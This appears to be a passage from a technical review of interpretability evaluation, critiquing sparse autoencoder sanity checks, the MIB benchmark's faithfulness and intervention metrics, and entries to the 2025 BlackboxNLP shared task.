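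Two earlier studies, one of models trained on chess games and the other of single-layer language models, had found that random networks did worse. Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts in chess needn't be rare in the way that words are, so a random network may not pass them on in a form that an SAE can find. They add that the single-layer result matches what they saw in small models. Both replies are reasonable, and they imply that each new setting needs its own random-network baseline, because a gap between trained and random networks in one setting doesn't guarantee a gap in another.

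### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data they made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones.

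They also ran these designs on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs came last of the four, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked them first among the designs they tested. The two teams measured recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK. Still, Matryoshka SAEs fell behind two designs they had beaten in the other study, so data with known answers doesn't by itself produce a stable ranking.

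On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had restricted training. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which contains the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the first version, they fixed the decoder at random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the model's activations, and trained only the rest. In the second, they fixed the encoder's weights at random. In the third, they trained the decoder directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

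The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

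The SAE with directions kept near random scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", citing 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, but the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything. Picking the best of three baselines for each score overstates how well the baselines do, just as picking the best of ten results overstates how well a new design does.

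Their significance tests also suggest that the baselines come close to trained SAEs but don't match them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds each, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The closeness of the baselines is still a problem for the scores. A gap of 0.03 on sparse probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin would require from single runs, and people promote new designs on gaps of that size.

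The RAVEL results need the most careful interpretation. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 because it preserves every other fact but never changes the target. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on the later Gemma layer and 0.53 on Llama, so the baselines' similar scores there provide little information. On the Gemma layer in the table, truly random directions scored 0.554, only slightly above the score for doing nothing. The claim that random features match trained ones at causal editing therefore depends on the version whose directions could move a little.

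Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically zero chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random directions, and conclude that the SAE can't have aligned its latents with real features. Full alignment is impossible, but latents can align partly with features. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a chosen feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the SAE can learn a lot within this limit.

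A stricter version of the experiment partly answers this objection. Raising the required similarity to 0.95, which limits alignment with a feature to about 0.3, lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.728 to 0.681. In an ordinary SAE, most directions had barely moved after 5% of training, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variance. Much of an SAE's performance may come from an encoder that learns to select well from mostly arbitrary directions.

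Some of an SAE's weights still have to be trained for it to score well. Chanin tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted only so that the usual number of latents fired, and it did much worse than the original on all six of his evaluations. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.291, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.744. Guessing scores about 0.5 on sparse probing, so someone who saw only the 0.744 could mistake it for a weak but meaningful result.

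Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three handicapped versions on the same data, run the same evaluations, and report the gap for each score. Training the three extra SAEs would roughly quadruple the compute needed for training, and each SAE took them about 12 hours on one graphics card. That seems manageable for a paper whose main claim is that its latents are meaningful.

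### What a successful edit is evidence for

RAVEL is the SAEBench score that comes closest to the causal evidence researchers want. When swapping latents makes the model place Paris in Japan, the swap has caused a real change in the model's behaviour. It is puzzling, then, that nearly random latents can do this as well as trained ones.

RAVEL can find an edit that changes the country even if no single latent means "country", because it uses labelled examples to choose which latents to swap. With 160 latents active on an average word, "Paris" and "Tokyo" together activate up to about 320. Each latent adds its own direction to the activation, so the procedure searches an enormous number of possible sums for one that changes the country and little else. A large collection of slightly adjusted random directions can supply a combination whose total effect resembles that change.

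A good RAVEL score is therefore causal evidence that this combination of latents, chosen with the help of labels, can control the fact. It doesn't support the claim that the model represents countries with these latents, or that any one of them has its own meaning. Yet people usually want SAEs for claims like these, because they label latents one at a time and try to steer the model with them.

The dispute over permutation networks showed that an intervention must be able to fail when the claim it tests is false. For SAEs, a frozen baseline provides such a case, but SAEBench's published rankings mainly compare trained designs with each other.

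Intervening did help, however. Sparse probing barely separated trained directions from completely random ones (0.721 against 0.692), while RAVEL separated them clearly (0.720 against 0.554). RAVEL also detected the shuffled decoder that sae-probes missed. The intervention made the test harder to pass by accident, but the baseline was still needed to interpret a passing score.

### Different latents from the same data

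Korznikov and colleagues consider the reply that SAEs may capture concepts in groups of latents, even if single latents mean little. They point out that this would undermine labelling latents individually. They also tested probes that use five latents, and the best baselines came within 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained SAEs. Five latents are a small group, so this only partly tests the reply.

If an SAE discovers the units that a model uses, training it again from a different random seed should find the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. The newer TopK design depended more on the seed than an older design did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and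 Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

The latents that don't reappear across training runs may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Still, different runs tended to find the same small subspace, a group of related directions, and divide it into latents differently, so the unstable latents weren't pure noise.

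This supports the idea that some structure exists only at the level of groups, and it is a problem for any benchmark that gives a whole SAE one score. Two runs could score equally well even if most of their latents differed, and a researcher couldn't use the score to decide which latents to rely on. Anyone who wants to base a claim on one latent can at least train a second SAE from another seed and check whether that latent reappears.

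## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring by intervention

Only two of SAEBench's eight scores, RAVEL and unlearning, test whether chosen latents affect what a language model does. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and 22 colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses this kind of test for all its scores on ordinary language models. Each score comes from replacing activations and checking what the model then outputs.

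MIB has two tracks. For circuit localization, a researcher submits either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component, and MIB's software builds the circuits from the scores. For causal variable localization, a researcher submits a featurizer and a place in the network to apply it, and claims that certain coordinates hold one quantity, such as the carried 1 in a sum.

### Fixed counterfactuals and hidden names

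A swap reveals only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of second prompt determines what a circuit has to contain. If the first prompt has John giving Mary an apple, the second could have Mary giving John the apple, which makes "John" the right answer. Both names appear in both prompts, so the circuit can leave out a component that only records which names are present. If the second prompt uses three unrelated names instead, the circuit has to include that component.

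MIB therefore supplies the second prompt, called a counterfactual input, along with the first. The tasks are the Mary and John sentence, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them extensively and the other two because researchers hadn't. The language models range from GPT-2 small, which performs only the Mary and John task, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, which performs all of them.

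Some of the data is private and contains names and objects that don't occur in the public part. This protects against circuits or featurizers that work only for the names a researcher trained on. It protects less against ones that depend on sentence patterns, because the private prompts follow the same format as the public ones. A score on the public test set protects against neither problem if researchers compare many variants on it and report the best.

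### Two areas under one curve

MIB measures the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, such as the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. m(C) is its value when everything outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value, and m(∅) is its value when everything in the network does. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

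Subtracting m(∅) changes the faithfulness score considerably. GPT-2 small's average gap on the Mary and John task is 3.56. If the counterfactual makes the other name correct, the gap for an empty circuit is about −3.56. A circuit with a gap of 1.78 then has a faithfulness of (1.78 + 3.56) / 7.12, or 0.75. The older formula, which divides the circuit's gap by the model's, gives 0.50 for the same circuit.

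Miller and colleagues found that even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The older formula averages the gaps before dividing, which gives 89%. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 138%, because the sentence on which the model was nearly undecided then counts as much as the other. On the real circuit, they also got higher scores when the giver's name came first in the sentence, and when they averaged their replacement values over more sentences.

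MIB uses the same scoring procedure for every method, so differences between two methods' scores can't come from differences in procedure. But this doesn't remove the problem Miller and colleagues found, because another reasonable procedure might rank the same methods differently.

A discovery method usually produces a ranking of connections, which gives a different circuit at each size. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at many sizes and summarises the resulting curve. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two summary scores are

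CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues use both because some researchers use "circuit" to mean the part of the network responsible for doing the task well, while others mean the smallest part that copies the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

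The trapezoidal rule approximates these areas by multiplying the width of each interval by the average height at its ends. Suppose a method has faithfulness 0.2 for a circuit so small that its size rounds to zero, 0.8 when half the connections remain, and 1.0 for the full network. Its CPR is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.70. The distances of these faithfulness values from 1 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so its CMD is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The table compares this method with one whose middle circuit outperforms the model.

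| | Faithfulness at size 0 | At size 0.5 | At size 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle circuit below the model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Middle circuit above the model | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The second method scores better on CPR and worse on CMD, but with so few points, the CMD result depends on the approximation. The second curve has to pass through 1 as it rises from 0.2 to 1.4, but the rule averages the distances at the two ends without accounting for the crossing. If faithfulness rose in a straight line, the true area would be about 0.27, better than the first method's 0.30. Measuring more sizes reduces this error.

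Some circuits outperform the model. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) report a CPR of 1.17 for one method on multiple-choice questions in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In the Mary and John task, some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and leaving them out raises the circuit's score above the model's. An explanation of the model should include those heads, though someone looking only for the part that does the task well should leave them out. Edin and colleagues also point out a flaw in CMD, which can get worse when a method correctly identifies such components.

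Neither area gives much weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 5% of the connections cover a twentieth of the horizontal axis, while those with at least half the connections cover half of it. Even a worthless ranking gets credit for the full network. MIB's last two sizes are 50% and 100%, so a method with zero faithfulness at every size but the last would have a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Random rankings scored between 0.25 and 0.32 in the comparison by Edin and colleagues.

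A method can do badly at small circuit sizes and lose little on CPR or CMD if its larger circuits work. This matters because people want circuits that are small enough to study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists minimality among its criteria for a circuit, meaning the circuit should be as sparse as possible while remaining faithful.

### The methods and the winner

The obvious way to rank connections is to replace the activation on each one with its counterfactual value and record how much the answer changes. MIB includes this method as exact edge activation patching. It needs a separate run of the model for every connection, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

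Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together. For a connection from component i to component j, the estimate is

(aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂z/∂hⱼ

where aᵢ and ãᵢ are component i's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, hⱼ is the input to component j, and z is the output. So EAP multiplies the change in the activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes. This fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose z rises with h until both reach 1 and then stays flat, and the prompts give h values of 2 and 0. The swap changes z by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

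EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In this example, the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the right answer. The EAP-IG-inputs version finds these points by gradually moving the input words' vectors from one prompt to the other.

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods with uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns a mask over connections, and with information flow routes (IFR), which analyses attention patterns in an ordinary run without intervening. They also tried ranking whole components instead of connections, and using other replacement values. EAP-IG-inputs with counterfactual activations did best overall, and UGS also did well. Ranking connections worked better than ranking components. Later submissions, including one that Edin and colleagues tested on the public data, have beaten these scores.

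Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov helped invent EAP-IG before they co-wrote MIB. In the paper that introduced EAP-IG, they also argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness and that overlap between circuits is no substitute. MIB's main circuit scores follow that view. This connection is no reason to dismiss the result, since anyone can rerun the comparison, but it is a reason to check how the winning method does on other measures.

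One of these is whether EAP-IG gives the same circuit twice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that EAP-IG's circuits change significantly when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tests the effect of choices within the method. On a task about comparing years, researchers changed both how EAP-IG-inputs combined its scores across prompts and which replacement values it used. The resulting circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the typical one, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no connections in common.

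A network with redundant parts may have several different circuits that are all faithful. The 2026 work on variance proposes a method that is more stable than EAP-IG and about as faithful, which also shows that faithfulness doesn't measure stability. A researcher who wants to claim that a particular connection matters needs to know whether it appears in other samples, which a good CPR doesn't show.

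### One network with a known circuit

Faithfulness on an ordinary model has no clear upper or lower limit, so Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model, an InterpBench network with a known circuit. They score methods on this network by AUROC, as InterpBench does.

The AUROC results conflict with the faithfulness scores. Exact edge patching had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, below the 0.44 for a random ranking. EAP-IG-inputs and IFR, which involves no intervention, both had an AUROC of 0.71.

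Mueller and colleagues say exact patching failed because it changes one connection at a time, while connections work together. Edin and colleagues give an example of how this can hide an important component. An attention head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If an experimenter removes its attention to one word, the head shifts that attention to the other and its output stays the same, so each word looks unimportant unless the experimenter removes attention to both.

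This is a real weakness of exact patching, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Edin and colleagues prove that the same redundancy also makes gradients nearly vanish, so EAP-IG-inputs should suffer too, yet it scored 0.71. Exact patching also did very well on GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that compensate for missing ones. Finally, missing true connections would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance. An AUROC far below that means the method systematically ranked true connections below false ones. One possible cause is that true connections pushed against the right answer, since a ranking from most helpful to most harmful would put those below connections that do nothing.

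The tie between IFR and EAP-IG-inputs is awkward for a benchmark built around causal evidence, but it may reflect the network more than the methods. InterpBench's training penalises spare components whenever they affect the answer, and training can avoid that penalty by making their outputs very small. A method that looks for large contributions could then find the circuit without testing what any component does. In a language model, however, a component can have a large output without affecting the answer.

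Researchers also can't learn much about a method in general from testing it on a single network. Even the random ranking scored 0.44 on this network, although guessing should average 0.5.

MIB also leaves open whether faithfulness and AUROC would give conflicting results on the same network. Exact patching did well on CMD in GPT-2 small and badly on AUROC in a much smaller, specially trained network, so the difference between the networks might explain the contrast. CMD's weighting may also contribute. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% of the connections, and matched the model from 2% onwards, would have a CMD of only 0.015. If the true circuit made up 1% of the network, missing it would therefore barely raise a method's CMD.

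### Testing faithfulness within one network

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits for the same network. They used ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits in ordinary models, including the one for Mary and John. They made rival circuits without using a discovery method, by replacing some parts of the original circuit with the same number from outside it, so the circuits compared were always the same size.

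They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, in the year-comparison task, a correct answer. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this check.

The table shows the share of pairs of rival circuits that faithfulness misranked under two kinds of replacement.

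| Networks | Values from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Ten InterpBench networks | 0.7–16.3% | 8.4–70.2% |
| Four tasks in ordinary models | 4.4–7.8% | 18.6–53.4% |

These results support MIB's decision to take replacement values from other prompts. Some of the remaining misrankings are also trivial. When faithfulness wrongly ranked a rival above the published Mary and John circuit, the rival was worse by 0.33 percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so that difference is one answer in 300. But even with values from other prompts, they found 1,471 misranked pairs of rivals in which the higher-ranked circuit was at least 5 points worse.

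The problem was more common among circuits produced by discovery methods. For EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order in the ordinary models. One reason may be that these circuits are closer in quality than ones made by random edits, and so harder to rank. Researchers also need the score most when they have to choose among several plausible circuits like these.

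Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the intervention. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it still works with unusual inputs. They restored some of the normal signals in 100 persistent misrankings and reversed the preference in 96. This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to misrankings, but they selected these cases, so the 96% doesn't apply to misrankings in general.

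Their behavioural standard is also limited, because they ran the circuits with replaced activations when they checked the answers, and two circuits could agree with the model equally often through different connections. The experiment shows that selecting by faithfulness can favour a circuit that reproduces behaviour less well, but it doesn't measure how many true connections each circuit contains. Because single scores are fragile, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways. This reveals disagreements between scores, but researchers still have to decide which score bears on their claim.

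### Carrying the one

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what information they represent. MIB's second track tests claims about that information. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm for the task and picks one of its variables. For addition, this could be the carry, which is 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

To compute 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, the last digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If the algorithm computes the first sum with the carry from the second, it still writes 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so it answers 32.

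The experimenter then does the same to the network. They run it on both sums, apply the featurizer to the activation vector at the chosen place, and copy only the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. They convert the result back into an ordinary activation vector and let the network finish. If it answers 32, the intervention counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over n such pairs:

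IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't.

A wrong answer of 42 means the swap had no effect, and 77 means it copied the whole second sum. If the coordinates held the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry, the network would output 72.

The two sums in each pair still have to differ in their carry. If the carry is the same, the algorithm's answer doesn't change, and a swap that does nothing counts as a success. If half of the pairs had matching carries, a useless featurizer would score 50% on a network that adds correctly. An IIA therefore needs a baseline, and MIB includes one that swaps the entire vector without any featurizer.

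### Rotations, masks and sparse autoencoders

The raw numbers in an activation vector often mix several quantities. For example, a network might store the last digit u and the carry c as two numbers, u + c and u − c, so that the carry can be recovered only from both together. For 17 + 25, u is 2 and c is 1, so the vector is (3, 1). For 30 + 47, u is 7 and c is 0, so the vector is (7, 7). Copying the first number from the second vector into the first gives (7, 1), which stands for a last digit of 4 and a carry of 3. Copying the second number instead also gives wrong values for both.

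Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this by learning new directions in which to swap. If h is the vector from the first sum and h′ the vector from the second, the new vector is

h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where the columns of Q are the learned directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. In the example, the right direction is (1, −1)/√2. Swapping along it gives (2, 2), which keeps the last digit at 2 and sets the carry to 0.

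Masking is a simpler method that uses a fixed set of coordinates and learns which ones to swap. Mueller and colleagues applied masks to the raw dimensions of the vector, to its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

DAS generally did best, and masks over raw dimensions and principal components also did well. SAE latents outperformed raw dimensions only on one variable in Gemma-2, the continent a city belongs to. Results for SAE latents ranged from nearly as good as the best methods to nearly as bad as the worst. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear featurizers later improved the scores in this track.

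Comparing SAEs with DAS isn't quite fair, because only DAS learns its directions from labelled examples of the variable. Comparing SAEs with raw dimensions is fairer, because the masks were learned from labels in both cases. Researchers don't expect a single raw dimension to correspond to one concept, so SAE latents should have had a clear advantage if they were the units in which the model represents such variables.

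The methods barely found the carry. The featurizers may have been too weak, or the experimenters may have looked in the wrong places. Or the model may not add the way children learn to at school. A network can get sums right without computing a separate carry, in which case no featurizer should find one. MIB can't distinguish these explanations, since no one knows how the model adds. It scores a method and a hypothesis together, so a low score doesn't show which is at fault.

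### Training on the quantity that MIB scores

Another concern about a high IIA for DAS is that DAS optimises almost exactly what MIB measures. It learns its directions by running swaps on training examples and adjusting Q until the network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, and IIA counts how often that happens. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations instead, so some of DAS's advantage was to be expected, whatever its directions represent. Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two lead authors, also led the work that introduced DAS.

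Held-out data addresses part of this problem. With enough freedom, training could find directions that give the right answers only on the training examples. Such directions would fail in MIB, which scores them on new examples, including private ones. A good held-out score shows that the control over the model's behaviour generalises.

A high score doesn't show that the model normally uses the directions found in training. Suppose one coordinate records the carry but later layers ignore it, while a second coordinate would affect the answer but is zero in every ordinary run. The model then uses neither coordinate to carry the one. The vector is (1, 0) when there is a carry and (0, 0) when there isn't. Training could find the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. If we take the component along this direction from a sum without a carry and swap it into a sum with one, the vector becomes (0.5, −0.5).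 The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the answer changes, and with the right weights in later layers it changes to exactly what the algorithm predicts. This works just as well on new sums, because the same two vectors occur every time.

Researchers call misleading results like this interpretability illusions, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites them as a reason for more rigorous validation. In this example, the experimenter could expose the illusion by swapping the coordinates separately. Neither swap has an effect, because later layers don't use the first coordinate and the second is zero in both runs. If the model used the diagonal direction to carry the one, at least one of the swaps would have an effect. In a real network, the experimenter would first have to work out which parts of a learned direction the later layers can use, and computing IIA doesn't require that step.

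## The 2025 shared task: what competitors changed to raise their scores

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Competitors had reason to raise their scores in any way the rules allowed, so their entries help show what MIB rewards. Under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), they had from mid-May to 1 August to submit results. They could enter either track and leave out some models and tasks. They tuned their methods on public data and uploaded up to two entries a week, which the organisers scored on private test data.

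*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports ten methods from four teams, three in the circuit track and one in the variable track. This is a small sample, and the teams overlapped. Eight of the nine people on the variable team were also on one of the circuit teams, and two organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were on another circuit team. The organisers kept the leaderboard open to new entries after the workshop.

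### Which baseline to subtract

The organisers describe the gains in both tracks as notable, but the size of the circuit gain depends on which baseline figures one uses. The organisers label their tables as private-test scores, but their figures for the strongest baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, match the public-test figures in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper also gives the baseline's private-test scores, which are mostly better. The table shows both sets of baseline scores, with CPR (higher is better) before the slash and CMD (lower is better) after it.

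| Method and test set | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen, Mary and John | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs, public | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, private | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble, private | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Improved selection, private | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Mondorf and colleagues' best entry, the hybrid ensemble, raised average CPR from the private baseline's 1.59 to 1.83, with most of the gain on GPT-2, and left average CMD at 0.03. The last row is the entry by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Its CMD equalled the private baseline's on two of these three combinations and was worse on the third, although the organisers call its CMD scores especially strong. It may have done better on the other models it covered,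 for which neither paper gives a private baseline.

Even the ensemble's gain is hard to interpret. The private multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so an improvement from 1.15 to 1.19 could easily be luck. The baseline also varied between teams. When Nikankin and colleagues ran EAP-IG, it scored a CPR of 2.49 on GPT-2's public test, compared with the published 1.85. The 0.64 difference exceeds the ensemble's best gain of 0.54, and neither team explains it. Mondorf and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the baselines precisely either.

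The third circuit team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their method's CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 made it look like one of the best available, but on Qwen its CPR for the same task was only 0.35, barely better than a random ranking.

### One method, two circuits

The ensemble's scores on GPT-2 can't both describe the same circuits. CPR is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so

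CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk ≥ |1 − ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk| = |1 − CPR|

A CPR of 2.43 therefore implies a CMD of at least 1.43, but the entry's CMD was 0.03.

Nikankin and colleagues explain that a method produces one set of circuits for each metric because MIB's code ranks connections differently for CPR and CMD. Each connection has a score that is positive if the connection helps the model give the right answer and negative if it hinders this. For CPR, the code ranks connections by this score, so the most helpful ones rank highest. For CMD, it ignores the sign, so connections with large effects in either direction rank highest.

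This is legitimate, since the two metrics serve different purposes. But a reader who sees a high CPR next to a low CMD could easily conclude that both scores come from the same circuit, when the method found one circuit that outperforms the model and another that resembles it.

### Filtering unstable connections

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built circuits from them. When they recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data, 9.1% of the GPT-2 connections with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples, so they tried removing any connection whose sign was uncertain.

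The reasoning is good, because nobody should claim that a connection helps the model if another sample of sentences suggests that it hurts. Their test was looser than it looks, however. They computed a 95% interval as

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √τ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a connection's score over τ resamples. But σ already measures how uncertain the score is, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow, and running more resamples narrows it further without adding any data. A connection with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 over ten resamples gets an interval from 0.38 to 1.62 and looks reliably positive. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96.

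On the validation data, filtering alone raised CPR for all six combinations of model and task. It made CMD worse for four of them, and for Qwen on the Mary and John task CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Filtering seems to have removed connections that the model uses but that lower a circuit's CPR. If it had removed only measurement errors, the circuits should have resembled the model more closely.

The organisers suggest that removing inconsistent components may have made this team's circuits behave more like the whole model. The team's results mostly suggest the opposite, and the team left this filtering out of the combination it chose for CMD.

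For CMD, the team reserved a minimum share of each circuit for helpful connections, and chose the share for each model and task by trying nine values on the validation data. On the public test, this combination improved CMD in four of the six cases and worsened it in two. On GPT-2, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The gains are small enough that tuning alone could explain them. The tuned shares might reflect something about how each model works, but the team offers no evidence that they do.

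MIB normally builds a circuit greedily, starting at the output and adding the highest-ranked connections that feed into the parts already chosen. Nikankin and colleagues' most informative result came from replacing this with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set with the highest total score. In early experiments, the totals rose significantly but faithfulness hardly changed. They conclude that EAP-IG's scores differ from the connections' true importance, a problem the leaderboard doesn't show, so choosing the best set according to those scores doesn't help much.

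### Averaging several methods

Mondorf and colleagues averaged each connection's scores from plain EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Their hybrid ensemble averages the edge-pruning scores with the other three sets.

Averaging the three EAP methods could improve knowledge of the model without raising the score. All three estimate the effect of swapping one connection, and if their errors are independent, the average should be closer to the true effect. But in the organisers' tables, measuring the effect exactly gives a CPR of 1.21 on Qwen's version of the Mary and John task, while EAP-IG-inputs gives 1.63. The plain average of the three methods also did no better overall than EAP-IG-inputs, with a mean private CPR of 1.59 for each. It scored higher than EAP-IG-inputs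 on the Mary and John task but lower on multiple choice, with 0.79 compared to 1.15.

Edge pruning brought the competition closer to direct optimisation of the benchmark. Mondorf and colleagues searched for settings that minimised CMD − CPR on the validation data. CMD could improve by only a few hundredths, while CPR could rise by tenths, so the search mostly favoured settings that raised CPR. One setting determined how to decide whether a connection helps or hurts. The search selected a new gradient-based calculation for GPT-2 and reused the signs from EAP-IG for Qwen. Whether a connection was classed as helpful therefore depended partly on which option scored better, not only on the connection's effect in the model.

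MIB includes one network whose circuit is known, which could have helped to separate knowledge of the circuit from fit to the benchmark, but the organisers' table lists no scores for the competitors' methods on that network. The organisers say that there was no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric. They also call for comparisons of running time and more detailed tests of when each method works. The ensembles found circuits that perform the task better under MIB's interventions, which some people want, but there is little evidence that they found more of the connections the models normally use.

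### The variable track

The gains in the variable track were larger. Lea Hirlimann and colleagues developed two extensions of DAS, which learns a rotation of the activation vector. Both change the training procedure by adding a squashing function, which compresses every coordinate to between −1 and 1. One also adds a small neural network.

On Llama-3.1, DAS had an average IIA of 75% for a city's continent, 58% for its country and 63% for its language. The simpler extension raised these to 84%, 70% and 72%, and the version with the neural network scored almost the same. But for the carried 1 in addition, the simpler extension scored 53% against 54% for DAS. The organisers list no score for the version with the neural network on that variable.

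The organisers warn that a non-linear featurizer might find almost any variable, including ones that aren't in the model, and ask for more controls to rule this out. The warning may be less relevant to these two entries than to future ones, because the organisers say the neural network operates only during training. If so, the map used in the test is an ordinary rotation, and the extra step helped to find a better one. The simpler version did equally well, which also suggests that flexibility didn't raise the scores.

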